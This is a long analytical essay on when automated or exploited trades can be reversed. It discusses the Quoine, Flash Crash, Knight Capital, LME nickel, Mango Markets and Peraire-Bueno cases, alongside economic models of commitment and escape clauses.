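A month before the trades, Quoine posted a risk statement on its website warning that it might cancel a trade made at an "aberrant value". The judges held that the statement never became part of the contract, because users had no reasonable way of learning that a document titled as a list of risks had changed their terms. They added that it would not have helped Quoine anyway, because it covered system failures that produced a price the customer had not intended, and B2C2's software had quoted exactly what Boonen had programmed.

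The judges also refused to imply a term allowing Quoine to reverse trades at abnormal prices. Singapore's courts imply a term only where the parties never considered the issue, and this contract already ruled out reversal. Companies often add a note to invoices so that nobody treats them as final. Daley (2019), writing for the law firm DLA Piper, thinks even a similar note might have given Quoine an argument. Stock exchanges go further and publish rules for cancelling plainly erroneous trades.

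Quoine could easily have reversed the trades by editing its own database, without a hard fork, but it had no right to do so because it had promised that trades would be final.

B2C2 also claimed that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust, meaning that Quoine was only looking after coins that belonged to B2C2. The trial judge agreed, because Quoine kept customers' assets separate from its own. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim without deciding whether anyone can hold bitcoin on trust. Separation alone does not show an intention to create a trust. Quoine's chief technical officer had also testified that the coins in its wallet did not have to match customers' balances, and he compared the arrangement to a bank account. Quoine therefore owed B2C2 a debt. A debt protects a customer less than a trust if an exchange fails, because creditors generally cannot claim assets that an insolvent company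 holds on trust.

### What the programmer knew

Quoine's main defense was that its customers had traded by mistake. One side's mistake rarely undoes a contract. In a case from 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats from a farmer, believing they were old. The sale stood even if the farmer knew the trainer was wrong about the oats, unless he also knew the trainer thought the contract promised old oats. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side actually knew that the other was mistaken about a basic term. Courts there may also cancel a contract under equity, a more flexible body of rules, if one side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

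These rules depend on what the people making a contract have in mind when they agree. Two programs made these trades in the middle of the night, so the majority considered the programmer's state of mind instead. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input, and its behavior could be traced to choices Boonen had made. The judges asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting by mistake would accept his offer, and whether he wrote the program to take advantage of that. The test did not require him to have foreseen the particular mistake. Anything he learned later, up to the moment of the trade, also counted, so an operator who discovers a fault and leaves the program running to profit from it cannot defend the trades by saying that the code was written in good faith.

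The evidence favored Boonen. He had chosen the preset price mainly to keep his software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He knew that the exchange might run out of offers, but had not considered the effect of forced purchases for indebted customers. His email was irrelevant because it showed what he thought after the trades. Since the contracts were valid, B2C2 was not unjustly enriched.

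The test gives programmers a reason not to think too hard. B2C2 won partly because Boonen "did not turn his mind in any detail" to when anyone would pay his price. A more careful programmer might have listed the possible causes and found that nearly all were malfunctions, which Quoine could have used as evidence. The court limits the problem by treating willful blindness as knowledge, but that doesn't cover a programmer who merely lacks curiosity.

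The knowledge test is also not fully settled, because the majority applied it only on the assumption that the customers had been mistaken about the terms of a trade. It held that they had in fact been mistaken about how the exchange would work. On that reasoning, the common-law defense would fail even against a programmer who had set a deliberate trap. The judges left open whether equity would go further.

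This is a problem for anyone who says that The DAO's code was the whole contract. If it was, investors who misunderstood the code were mistaken about the terms, and the attacker must have known they were, having written a program specifically to use the flaw. Quoine could not prove that Boonen had any such knowledge.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, the only dissenting judge, agreed that Quoine had no contractual right to cancel and that there was no trust, but he would have let Quoine undo the trades under equity. He asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. If the only possible explanation was some gross error, the other side could cancel. Boonen's email showed that he had recognized the error almost as soon as he saw the trades.

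Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who trade through them do not accept the risk of every malfunction. He held this view even though Quoine had been careless, because the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable. Quoine could also have written better terms, but Mance observed that this is true of most mistakes, and that courts still correct some of them.

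The table compares the two approaches, assuming that the customers' mistake is one the law recognizes and that no innocent third party has acquired the bitcoin.

| Situation | Majority | Mance |
|---|---|---|
| Boonen sets the price to keep his software running, as he did | Trades stand | Quoine may cancel |
| He sets it because only a malfunction could lead anyone to pay it | Quoine may cancel | Quoine may cancel |
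| He learns of the fault before the trades and leaves the program on to profit | Quoine may cancel | Quoine may cancel |
| The price is unusual, but a market crash could explain it | Trades stand | Trades stand |

The majority found Mance's approach artificial. Both sides had agreed to trade without knowing whether a contract would result or on what terms, and neither had bargained for a chance to review it. In terms of precommitment, they had given up that chance, and a judge who restored it afterwards would be changing the deal.

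For these trades, Mance's result seems fairer. Nobody could have thought that ether was worth 250 times the market rate, and B2C2 did not show that a reversal would leave it worse off than before. But his rule would leave traders unsure of their gains until somebody had reviewed them, and trading software can act on those gains before then. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin through nine other exchanges. Mance would have protected innocent buyers, so B2C2 might have had to replace those coins at whatever price it could get.

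### What B2C2 won

B2C2 won the case but did not get the bitcoin back. The trial judge refused to order Quoine to return the coins because their price had risen so much that doing so would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. He confirmed in a later ruling on the remedy, the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), that B2C2 would receive only money. A further hearing would set the amount if the parties could not agree. No assessment or settlement seems to have become public.

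The amount would depend heavily on the date of valuation. Bitcoin cost about $1,300 when the dispute began and $3,908 around the time of the trial judgment, according to Finance Magnates' *Singapore Court Favors B2C2 in $12 Million Dispute with Quoine*. The 3,085 bitcoin that Quoine had deducted from B2C2's account therefore rose from about $4 million to about $12 million. If Quoine had to pay only the 2017 value plus interest, breaking the contract would have cost Quoine much less than honoring it.

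England's High Court has since taken a similar approach to remedies. It refused to order the delivery of cryptocurrency that one party owed another and left damages to a separate hearing, according to RPC's *Crypto damages quantification*. But no later decision appears to have applied or rejected the knowledge test.

### Programs that nobody can foresee

The trial judge expected the law on knowledge to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence with "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore's rules on mistake, explains that the majority's test suits simpler programs because each step towards their output reflects a decision by the programmer.

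Suppose B2C2 had instead used a system that learned by trial and error which prices earned the most. It might have learned that extremely high offers sometimes pay off when an exchange has almost no other orders, and offered ether at 10 bitcoin although nobody had entered that price. A court that asked whether the programmer had meant to profit from mistakes would probably have to answer no, however often the system profited from them. Firms could then escape the mistake rules by using software they do not understand.

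The majority's test depends on whether somebody could foresee the kind of offer a program would make, and whether the program is deterministic is a poor guide to that. A trained neural network with fixed settings gives the same output for the same input, unless someone adds randomness, but its makers may have no idea what it will offer in an unfamiliar market. B2C2's much simpler program also did something that Boonen had not thought through.

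One part of the majority's test may still apply, because it also counts what the person running a program learns before the trade. If a firm left its system running after its records showed that the system made most of its money from other people's malfunctions, the firm would struggle to claim ignorance. Mance's test would work unchanged, since it depends on the trade and the state of the market, not on who wrote the software. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Smart legal contracts under English law*, the Law Commission thinks the existing rules on shared mistakes are adequate, but those on one-sided mistakes may need adapting for contracts that computers make autonomously.

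### Who pays when courts cannot help

The appeal ruling came almost three years after the trades and still did not set the amount of damages. A delay like this is hardest on whoever does not have the money. Quoine had already taken the bitcoin back, so B2C2 had to wait. After an exploit on a blockchain, the attacker usually has the assets, and the victim waits while those assets move further away.

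Addleshaw Goddard's *Smart Contracts* notes that if nobody can change the ledger, a court can order the recipient to make an equal and opposite payment. The Singapore judges discussed a 2018 Canadian case in which the company Copytrack had mistakenly sent an investor ether worth about C$400,000 instead of its own, less valuable tokens. Copytrack at least knew whom it had paid, and the court allowed it to trace and recover the ether even though the ether had since gone to third parties.

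An anonymous attacker can ignore a court order, and a court cannot seize coins without the key that controls them. Victims then have to bear the loss or sue someone they can find, such as a promoter or developer. Suing a developer may be fair if the developer was careless, but the attacker still keeps the money.

Lawsuits are also impractical for small sums. An insurer will not sue a passenger to recover $200 paid out because of a false flight record, and a passenger wrongly denied the same sum will not sue either. A bad data feed could produce thousands of such errors in a day, and the total loss might be ruinous.

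Even a winning claimant may not be paid. Quoine later became part of the FTX group and filed for bankruptcy with it in November 2022, according to the Singapore International Commercial Court's *Re Quoine Pte Ltd and others* (2025). The plan for paying the group's creditors took effect in January 2025, nearly eight years after the trades. If Quoine still owed B2C2 damages when it filed, B2C2 would have had to claim them alongside the other creditors.

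## The case for reversal under rules fixed in advance

Quoine had promised that trades were final and had no valid rule for undoing faulty ones. Stock exchanges usually have such a rule and publish how far a price must stray before they will cancel a trade, who decides, and how long a trader has to ask. People who favor this approach agree that traders need to rely on outputs, but they think some outputs are so plainly wrong that enforcing them helps only a lucky counterparty. They therefore want to settle the exceptions before anyone knows who will benefit.

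The timing of the rule matters because, before an erroneous trade, a firm can't tell whether it will be the one that accidentally sells at a penny or the one that buys, so it has reason to want a sensible rule. After the trade, the firm knows which side it was on and will argue for whichever rule makes it more money.

### A promise with a price for breaking it

Economists who built on Kydland and Prescott's exception for emergencies had to keep governments from using it routinely, so their escape-clause models attach a penalty to its use. In one of them, a government hands monetary policy to a central banker who is stricter about inflation than it is, but keeps the power to dismiss him if it accepts a penalty. After an ordinary shock to the economy, dismissal isn't worth the penalty, so the banker stays strict and the public expects him to. After an extreme shock, he knows that the government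 would rather accept the penalty than put up with him, so he gives way, and the government gets flexibility without having to dismiss him.

The same reasoning applies to an exchange. Suppose that reversing a batch of bad trades would save *s* dollars. Traders who expect reversals rely less on their trades, for instance by keeping spare cash in case a gain disappears. Let *r* be the harm this does, in dollars, for each reversal they expect. The exchange decides after traders have taken these precautions, so it considers only *s* and reverses whenever *s* > 0. The best policy to commit to in advance is to reverse only when *s* > *r*. If the exchange has to pay a charge *c* for each reversal, it will choose to reverse only when *s* > *c*, so setting *c* = *r* leads it to follow the best policy.

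Suppose that reversing a year's five errors would save $2 million, $5 million, $8 million, $40 million and $200 million respectively, and that *r* is $10 million. The exchange pays any charge to the traders who lose by the reversal, so the charge transfers money without destroying it.

| Arrangement | Errors reversed | Saved | Harm to reliance | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs are final | None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
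| Reversal is free | All five | $255m | $50m | $205m |
| Reversal costs $10m | The two largest | $240m | $20m | $220m |
| Reversal costs $50m | The largest | $200m | $10m | $190m |

Finality comes last here because of the two large errors. Without them, free reversal would lose $15 million and finality would do better. Elem and Talmon's finding that rare catastrophes account for most of the losses from blockchain exploits therefore favors keeping some form of reversal, provided that using it is expensive.

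The table also shows that a commitment can be too strong. *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* (Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan, 1992) observes that a stronger commitment to an exchange rate brings a larger penalty for deviating, which is a key reason policymakers hold back from strong commitments. The penalty also reduces the net gain if it only harms the exchange's reputation, because nobody receives what the exchange loses. In the example, a wasted $10 million charge on each of two reversals would cut the net gain from $220 million to $200 million, slightly less than with no charge.

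### Removing the choices that nobody needs

Another way to limit discretion is to rule some choices out. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied a person who decides now how much freedom to leave herself later over spending and saving. She wants room to respond to what she learns in the meantime, but she also expects temptation. They found that the best set of options for her to keep always sets a minimum level of savings.

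A small example shows why. She has $60 to divide, and her need to spend, θ, will be 1 in an ordinary month and 2 in a month with medical bills. Looking ahead, she wants to maximize

θ ln(spending) + ln(saving),

which means spending 60θ/(θ + 1). When the month comes, temptation halves the weight she gives to saving, and she spends 60θ/(θ + ½). So she wants to spend $30 in an ordinary month but would spend $40, and in a month with bills she wants to spend $40 but would spend $48.

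Nobody else can check how much she needs, so her rule can't depend on it, but she can commit to saving at least $20. This stops her from spending $48 and still lets her meet any real need, because $40 is enough even in the bad month. She still overspends by $10 in an ordinary month. A higher minimum would reduce that but leave her short in the bad month.

An exchange can do something similar by promising never to cancel a trade close to the market price. It rarely has an honest reason to cancel such a trade, so it gives up little by promising this, and the promise removes the temptation to rescue a favored customer from an ordinary loss.

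In an earlier version of the paper, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2003) set out conditions under which a simple minimum is the best rule. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, corrected the published results and showed that, with two possible states such as the two months above, the best plan can instead involve "money-burning", meaning she could spend more only by throwing some money away. So a penalty that benefits nobody can still be worth having, although it wasn't in the exchange example.

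Unlike the saver, whose need is private, an exchange can write a rule that depends directly on the price of a trade, which everyone can see. In 2010 the American stock exchanges had only partly done this.

### Twenty minutes in May

In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The staffs of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, described it twelve days later in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Most shares followed the general fall, but some fell much further. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, had traded near $40 shortly before. They dropped from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds, then recovered within moments.

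Trades at a penny were possible because of stub quotes, which are offers at prices where the market-maker never expects to trade. Market-makers had to offer both to buy and to sell, and those who wanted to stay out of the market used stub quotes to meet the requirement. When the serious buyers withdrew, automatic sell orders were filled at the stub prices. This was much like B2C2's offer to sell ether at 10 bitcoin, except that the market-makers did not get to keep what they had bought.

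The exchanges already had rules that allowed them to cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, but the rules didn't set how far off a price had to be. After the event, the exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, decided to cancel trades between 2:40 and 3:00 if the price was at least 60% away from the last one at or before 2:40. For the more common mistakes, which involve one or a few stocks, they typically used 10% to 20%.

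In all, they cancelled 20,761 of the more than 7 million trades made in those twenty minutes. The cancelled trades were in 326 securities, and the shares involved were worth $212.4 million at 2:40 prices. About 70% of the securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments but trade like a single share. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* noted that many more trades at badly depressed prices stood.

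For a share worth $40 at 2:40, the cut-off was $16. An investor whose automatic order sold at $15 got the share back, while one whose order sold at $17 lost $23. Investors learned the cut-off only after the market had closed. The two-hour threshold in flight insurance is just as arbitrary, but customers know it when they buy the policy.

The late choice was hardest on traders who had hedged. Suppose a firm bought a fund for $15 that had been worth $40 at 2:40, and at the same moment sold the shares inside it for $35, apparently locking in a $20 profit. The exchanges then cancelled the purchase but let the sale stand, because $35 was only 12.5% below the earlier price. Once prices returned to $40, the firm had to pay that much to replace the shares it had sold for $35, so it lost $5. If it had paid $17 for the fund, it would have kept the purchase and made $18, so firms that bought at the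 most extreme prices did worst, even though their purchases did the most to stop the fall.

Traders worried about this while prices were still falling. According to FOW, when automated systems shut themselves down, firms deciding whether to resume considered, among other things, the chance that exchanges would break their trades. This is the harm *r* from the model, and it arrived within minutes. If buyers stay out of a falling market because they can't tell which purchases will stand, the prospect of reversal makes the errors worse. But the firms were explaining their own conduct afterwards, and they also mentioned bad data and limits on their risk, so nobody can say how much of the withdrawal came from fear of cancellation.

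The futures market is a useful comparison because it fell at the same time and for related reasons. The Chicago exchange group CME had fixed a "no bust" range in advance, within which trades would not be cancelled. For its main stock index future, the range was six points either side. CME's system paused trading if the next trade would have set off a chain of automatic orders that pushed the price outside that range. This happened at 2:45:28, and the price rebounded after a five-second pause. CME Group reports that traders disputed no stock index futures trades from that period and that it cancelled none, while many share trades remained unsettled four days later. CME has an interest in telling the story this way, and a heavily traded index is easier to protect than thousands of separate shares and funds.

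The New York Stock Exchange also slows trading when a price moves sharply, and it had no trades to cancel. Some people suspected that its pauses had made matters worse on exchanges that were still open by sending orders there. Whether or not they were right, a safeguard on one exchange does limited good if the same share trades on a dozen others.

### Cut-offs that traders can look up

In September 2010 the SEC approved new rules that fixed in advance how far a trade's price must be from a reference price for the trade to be open to review. The reference price is usually that of the last trade before the suspected error. The cut-offs below still apply to ordinary shares during the main trading session.

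| What went wrong | Reference price | Minimum distance for cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than five shares affected | Up to $25 | 10% |
| Fewer than five shares affected | Over $25, up to $50 | 5% |
| Fewer than five shares affected | Over $50 | 3% |
| Five to 20 shares affected | Any | 10% |
| More than 20 shares affected | Any | 30% |

A trader normally has 30 minutes to ask for a review, and an official of the exchange decides, usually within another 30 minutes.

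Suppose a faulty program sells 1,000 shares at $37 and another 1,000 at $38.50 when the reference price is $40. The 5% band reaches down to $38, so the exchange can cancel the first sale, returning the shares to the seller and $37,000 to the buyer. The second sale stands, and the seller loses $1,500. The seller therefore bears mistakes of up to $2 a share and can ask for relief only from larger ones. The buyer at $38.50 can resell the shares at once without worrying that someone will take them back.

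The cut-off rises to 30% when more than 20 shares are involved, because when many prices fall together the cause may be bad news, and cancelling thousands of trades would break thousands of hedges. A firm whose software goes wrong in many shares at once therefore gets the least help from the rule, even though a bigger accident does more damage.

By 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms, had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that handled certain orders. On the eighth, new orders that day triggered an old function that no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* records that in 45 minutes, while processing 212 small customer orders, Knight's system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Before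 the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

Knight lost more than $460 million and asked for relief. Because 154 stocks were affected, the exchanges applied the 30% cut-off and cancelled trades in only six of them. The loss averaged about $1.16 a share, so most of Knight's prices were probably bad but not absurd. The firms on the other side had traded at believable prices, and many had presumably gone on to make other trades.

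The outcome was harsh, but Knight could have looked up the cut-off on any day of the previous two years. Within months, Knight agreed to sell itself to a rival. It later paid another $12 million to settle charges that it lacked adequate safeguards. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to the markets.

Regulators have since put more effort into preventing such trades. Under a system called Limit Up–Limit Down, exchanges won't execute a trade outside a moving band around the average price of the previous five minutes. For most of the day, the band is 5% for large companies' shares above $3 and 10% for most smaller companies' shares. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops everywhere for five minutes, so orders can't go to another exchange instead.

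When the bands are working, the faulty program in the example can't sell at $37. A trade inside the bands is generally not open to review, so traders know it is final as soon as they make it. Trades can still be cancelled when the bands are missing or fail. Before the market opens there are no bands, and the cut-off for cancelling trades in a $40 share doubles to 10%, so a sale at $37 would stand.

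The bands did fail in June 2024, when a fault in the data system that publishes them affected dozens of shares. Berkshire Hathaway's main stock, then worth over $600,000 a share, appeared to trade at $185. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades the same day. This was an easy case for the rule because no buyer could claim to have relied on such a price.

### The nickel trades

Fixed cut-offs suit familiar kinds of error. On 8 March 2022, managers at the London Metal Exchange (LME), the main market for industrial metals, dealt with a situation they had never seen before under a rule that set no cut-off. The facts come mostly from the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024).

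Nickel had been trading at under $30,000 a tonne. On 7 March, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, it closed at $48,078. Overnight it more than doubled, peaking at $101,365 at 6:08 a.m. A later investigation found that several firms, including the Chinese metals group Tsingshan, had large short positions, so they would lose money if the price rose. As it rose, they had to buy nickel to limit their losses, and other traders knew this. The buying pushed the price higher still.

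A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller in every LME trade and guarantees both sides. It collects collateral from its members, called margin, and asks for more when prices move. At a nickel price of about $80,000 a tonne, members would have had to find another $19.75 billion by nine o'clock. They had paid a record $7.05 billion the day before, when three of them missed a deadline. The LME expected at least five to default. The clearing house would then have had to take over their positions and buy nickel to close them, driving up the price and causing more defaults in what its chief executive called a "death spiral".

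The LME suspended nickel trading at 8:15. At nine, its managers met for 52 minutes to discuss what to do about the night's trades.

- They could let the trades stand and collect the full margin, which risked the spiral.
- They could let them stand but calculate margin at the previous day's closing price. Members would have owed only $570 million more, but the clearing house would have been guaranteeing trades at up to $100,000 with collateral based on $48,000.
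- They could change the prices, which would have bound people to deals they never made.
- They could cancel.

At 12:05 the LME announced that it was cancelling every nickel trade since midnight. Nobody at the meeting could say when the market had become disorderly, so Matthew Chamberlain, the LME's chief executive, chose the last time he was sure it had been orderly. The trades were worth $12 billion, according to Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*.

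### Why the courts upheld the cancellation

Two of the traders who had sold at high prices sued. The hedge fund Elliott claimed about $456 million in lost profits, and the trading firm Jane Street claimed about $15 million, according to The Independent's *US hedge fund loses £360m legal challenge against London Metal Exchange*. They lost in the High Court in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2023). Only Elliott appealed, and it lost again in October 2024.

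The LME's rules allowed it to cancel any trade "where the Exchange considers it appropriate". Both sides accepted that legislation narrowed this to exceptional cases. The Court of Appeal rejected Elliott's argument that the LME also needed a published policy on when it would cancel. The LME did need one for cancelling trades made by mistake, but these trades were intentional, and the problem was the state of the market. The judges thought that exceptional circumstances are hard to define beforehand and that "it may even be undesirable to attempt to do so".

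Elliott also complained that nobody had asked for its views, even though some members worried about margin had phoned Chamberlain and at least one had urged him to cancel. The judges accepted that fairness normally requires a hearing. But the decision was urgent, the suspension notice had warned that cancellation was possible, and traders had almost four hours to object. Elliott's only alternative was the $570 million option, which the LME had already rejected for good reason.

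Finally, Elliott claimed that the LME had interfered with its property. The law firm Linklaters explains that the judges regarded the cancelled deals as Elliott's property, but as property that had always been subject to the LME's power to cancel.

So the LME had fixed in advance who could undo a trade, but not when. The ruling makes sense as law, because courts are reluctant to second-guess an expert body in an emergency. But it gives a trader much less guidance than the American rules, under which a seller at $38.50 knows her trade is safe. An LME trader in the early hours of 8 March could learn only that the exchange might cancel trades if conditions became exceptional, and trading had gone on for more than eight hours before anyone told her they had.

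A rule could have covered much of this. The LME has since introduced daily price limits, set at 15% for nickel. Under that limit, nickel could have risen from its closing price of $28,919 on Friday 4 March to at most about $33,260 on Monday and $38,250 on Tuesday, and would have needed nine trading days to pass $101,000. Members would have had time to find money or negotiate. The limits would not have removed the short positions, many of which were in private deals outside the exchange, and a trader who urgently needs nickel is no better off if no one will sell within the limit. Still, the LME would have been deciding whether to reopen a market, and a mistake in that decision is easier to correct than a mistake in cancelling $12 billion of trades.

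The LME had price bands that night, but only to catch prices that traders had entered by mistake. At about 4:49, with nickel near $60,000, operations staff switched the bands off because the trades were genuine. In March 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the LME £9.2 million for inadequate controls. It found that the staff on duty overnight were too junior and had no training in spotting a disorderly market. It also found that removing the bands had sped up the price rise.

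The fine was for the LME's poor controls, and the cancellation itself cost the LME very little. British law protects it from damages for its acts as a regulator unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights, so sellers such as Elliott bore the loss. In the escape-clause model, the charge *c* was close to zero, apart from legal fees and the damage to the LME's reputation. The decision may still have been right, since the saving *s* may have been enormous. But because *c* was so low, traders can't tell from the decision how large *s* must be before the LME will cancel again.

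Making the LME compensate the sellers would have answered that question, but it would also have rewarded people for selling into a panic, and a bill that large might have threatened the exchange it was meant to discipline. Compensation based on each seller's costs, excluding the windfall, would be easier to defend. It would also have protected anyone who had hedged a sale and was left with only the hedge when the sale was cancelled.

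Nickel trading on the LME fell after the cancellations and took until about 2024 to recover. Lost trust may explain some of the fall, but the exchange also kept nickel trading closed during Asian hours for a year, and many firms had cut their positions after the losses of March 2022.

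## Whether an exploit that the code allows is fraud

Unlike Elliott, which sold nickel during a panic it had not caused, the trader Avraham Eisenberg profited from a price he had pushed up himself. In October 2022 he used that price to take more than $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform built from smart contracts. The platform's code allowed every step. Eisenberg called his trades "legal open market actions, using the protocol as designed", but American prosecutors charged him with fraud and market manipulation.

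### How Eisenberg made his own collateral

Mango's customers could deposit cryptocurrency and borrow other customers' deposits against it. They could also trade perpetual futures, which are bets on a price that have no end date. Holders of Mango's own token, MNGO, could vote on how to run the platform. MNGO cost about four cents, and few people traded it.

On 11 October Eisenberg put about $5 million into each of two accounts. He used one to sell the other roughly 480 million perpetual futures on MNGO, so any gain in one account would be a loss in the other. He then bought MNGO on the three exchanges that supplied prices to Mango's oracle, and the price rose more than tenfold within about half an hour. The table shows the effect in round numbers.

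| MNGO price | Buying account | Selling account |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cents, at the start | $5m | $5m |
| 14 cents | $53m | −$43m |
| 54 cents | $245m | −$235m |
| 54 cents, after he borrows $110m | $135m | −$235m |
| 4 cents, after he stops buying | −$105m | $5m |

A price rise of just over one cent wiped out the selling account's deposit. After that, an empty account owed the buying account its further gains, so nobody would ever pay them. Mango's program still counted these gains as collateral and let the trader borrow nearly everything other customers had deposited. When the price fell back, he left the loans unpaid.

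This kind of exploit is called oracle manipulation, though the oracle reported the price accurately. It works on any lender that values collateral at a price the borrower can move. If a borrower holds *N* contracts, raises the price by *d* and can borrow a share *k* of his gains, he can take out *kNd*, up to the total *L* that the lender has available. He gives up his deposits *D* and loses *S* on the tokens he bought to move the price, so the exploit pays when

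min(*kNd*, *L*) > *D* + *S*.

Here *L* was about $110 million and *D* about $10 million, so Eisenberg would have profited even if moving the price had cost him $99 million. It cost far less because the token was so thinly traded.

Lenders can cap *N* or lower *k*. They can also value collateral at an average price, which raises *S*. If Mango had used a one-hour average, Eisenberg would have had to push the market price to about $1.54 to bring the average to 54 cents in twenty minutes. But a slow average overvalues collateral when its price collapses.

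### The vote to let him keep $47 million

While still anonymous, Eisenberg offered to return part of the money if Mango used its $70 million treasury to cover the bad debts. He put this to a vote of MNGO holders and voted for it with about 33 million tokens of his own, but it failed. A few days later, a second proposal passed by a large majority. It required him to return about $67 million and let him keep about $47 million, which it called a bug bounty. The voters also agreed to drop any claims against him and not to pursue a criminal investigation.

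Companies normally offer a bug bounty in advance to people who report a flaw without using it. Mango's voters were negotiating with someone who already had their customers' money, and they might have recovered nothing if they refused. In January 2023 the company Mango Labs sued Eisenberg for the remaining $47 million, arguing that the agreement was invalid because he had obtained it under duress.

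The vote could not prevent a prosecution, because prosecutors act for the public and a victim's promise does not bind them. The FBI arrested Eisenberg in December 2022.

### Why the convictions did not last

In April 2024 a New York jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, threw out all three convictions on two grounds.

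The commodities convictions failed because prosecutors brought the case in the wrong district. Federal defendants have a right to be tried in a district where the crime took place. Eisenberg traded from Puerto Rico, and Subramanian found too little connection between the crime and the Southern District of New York. A ruling on venue does not clear a defendant, so prosecutors could in principle charge him again in the right district.

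Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, which requires a false statement. Prosecutors argued that by borrowing, Eisenberg had misrepresented the value of his collateral to Mango's program and implied that he would repay. But Mango had no terms of service that forbade manipulation or required borrowers to repay. The program checked whether an account, valued at the oracle's price, was worth enough to cover the withdrawal, and his was. Subramanian therefore found no proof that Eisenberg had said anything false.

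This reasoning looks narrow, because people often make implied statements. A diner who orders a meal implies that she will pay, even without signing anything, because everyone knows the custom. Mango's program, by contrast, was designed on the assumption that borrowers might vanish at any time, which is why it required collateral and did not require identification.

Eisenberg also argued that he could not have manipulated anything, because Mango's code allowed what he did. Subramanian did not accept this as an excuse for the purchases on the other exchanges. Mango's code could at most permit what people did on Mango, not what Eisenberg did on the three exchanges where he drove up the price. Even if every Mango customer had knowingly accepted the code as the whole agreement, people outside that agreement would still have traded at a price he had distorted.

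No appeal court appears to have changed the result since. In November 2026, *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) still described the charges as overturned. Prosecutors can at least appeal the wire fraud acquittal, because an appeal court that disagreed with Subramanian could restore the jury's verdict without another trial.

### A trap for trading bots

Eisenberg took money from people who had lent it out. The brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from the owners of trading bots designed to profit at other traders' expense.

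On Ethereum, validators take turns adding a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and the order of transactions within a block can be worth a lot of money. If a bot detects that somebody is about to buy a token, it can buy first, let that person's purchase push up the price, and then sell. Traders call this a sandwich, and it works best on tokens that few people trade.

Suppose an automated exchange holds $100 and 100 tokens, and prices each trade so that the product of the two balances stays at 10,000. A bot buys 50 tokens for $100. A customer then spends $100 and gets only 16.7 tokens, instead of the 50 she would have got without the bot. The bot sells its 50 tokens for $180 and makes $80. But if the last two steps don't happen, the bot has paid far too much for tokens that hardly anybody wants.

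MEV-Boost gives bots some protection. It is open-source software that lets validators leave the ordering of transactions to specialists called builders. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available from choosing the order.) A builder sends a block to a go-between called a relay, which shows the validator only the block's header (a short summary) and the builder's payment for using the block. The relay releases the contents only after the validator signs the header, which commits the validator to that block. So a validator should not be able to see a bot's trades until it is too late to change them.

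The brothers ran their own validators. In April 2023, when the network picked one of these validators to add a block, the brothers sent out eight transactions as bait for trading bots. According to *Why the Falsified Fields Didn’t Matter* (Chowdhary, 2026), the validator then signed a header in which two important fields were set to zero. The Ultrasound relay did not check those fields and released the block's contents. The brothers could then see the bots' trades, and they built a different block in which their own transactions replaced the bait.

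The table continues the example, and assumes that the brothers already hold 150 of the tokens.

| Step | Block the bot expected | Exchange then holds | Block the brothers built | Exchange then holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bot buys 50 tokens for $100 | $200, 50 tokens | Bot buys 50 tokens for $100 | $200, 50 tokens |
| 2 | Customer buys 16.7 tokens for $100 | $300, 33.3 tokens | Brothers sell 150 tokens for $150 | $50, 200 tokens |
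| 3 | Bot sells 50 tokens for $180 | $120, 83.3 tokens | Nothing | $50, 200 tokens |

Without the bot's purchase, the brothers' tokens would have fetched only $60, so they gain $90. The bot can now sell its 50 tokens for $10, so it loses the same $90. The real trades were more lopsided. Chowdhary reports that prosecutors showed the jury one in which a bot had paid $2.3 million for $8.25 worth of a token called Shiba Inu.

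Ethereum's program does penalize a validator that signs two competing blocks in the same turn, but the initial penalty at the time was about one ether, then worth roughly $1,800. The people who chose the penalty probably never imagined that a single block could be worth $25 million to a cheat, though a believer in finality could call it the price the code set for double signing and say that the brothers were free to pay it.

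### From hung jury to acquittal

Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 and called the case the first of its kind. The trial in Manhattan lasted about four weeks, and three traders were named as the victims, according to Aleks in *Bot wars on trial*. Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial in November 2025 because the jury could not agree. Prosecutors wanted to try the brothers again in 2026, according to Law360's *USA v. PERAIRE-BUENO*.

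On 16 November 2026, before any second trial, Clarke acquitted them of wire fraud, conspiracy to commit it and conspiracy to launder the proceeds. She had let the case go to trial in 2025 on an indictment that described specific misrepresentations, but she found that the prosecutors had not proved any that mattered.

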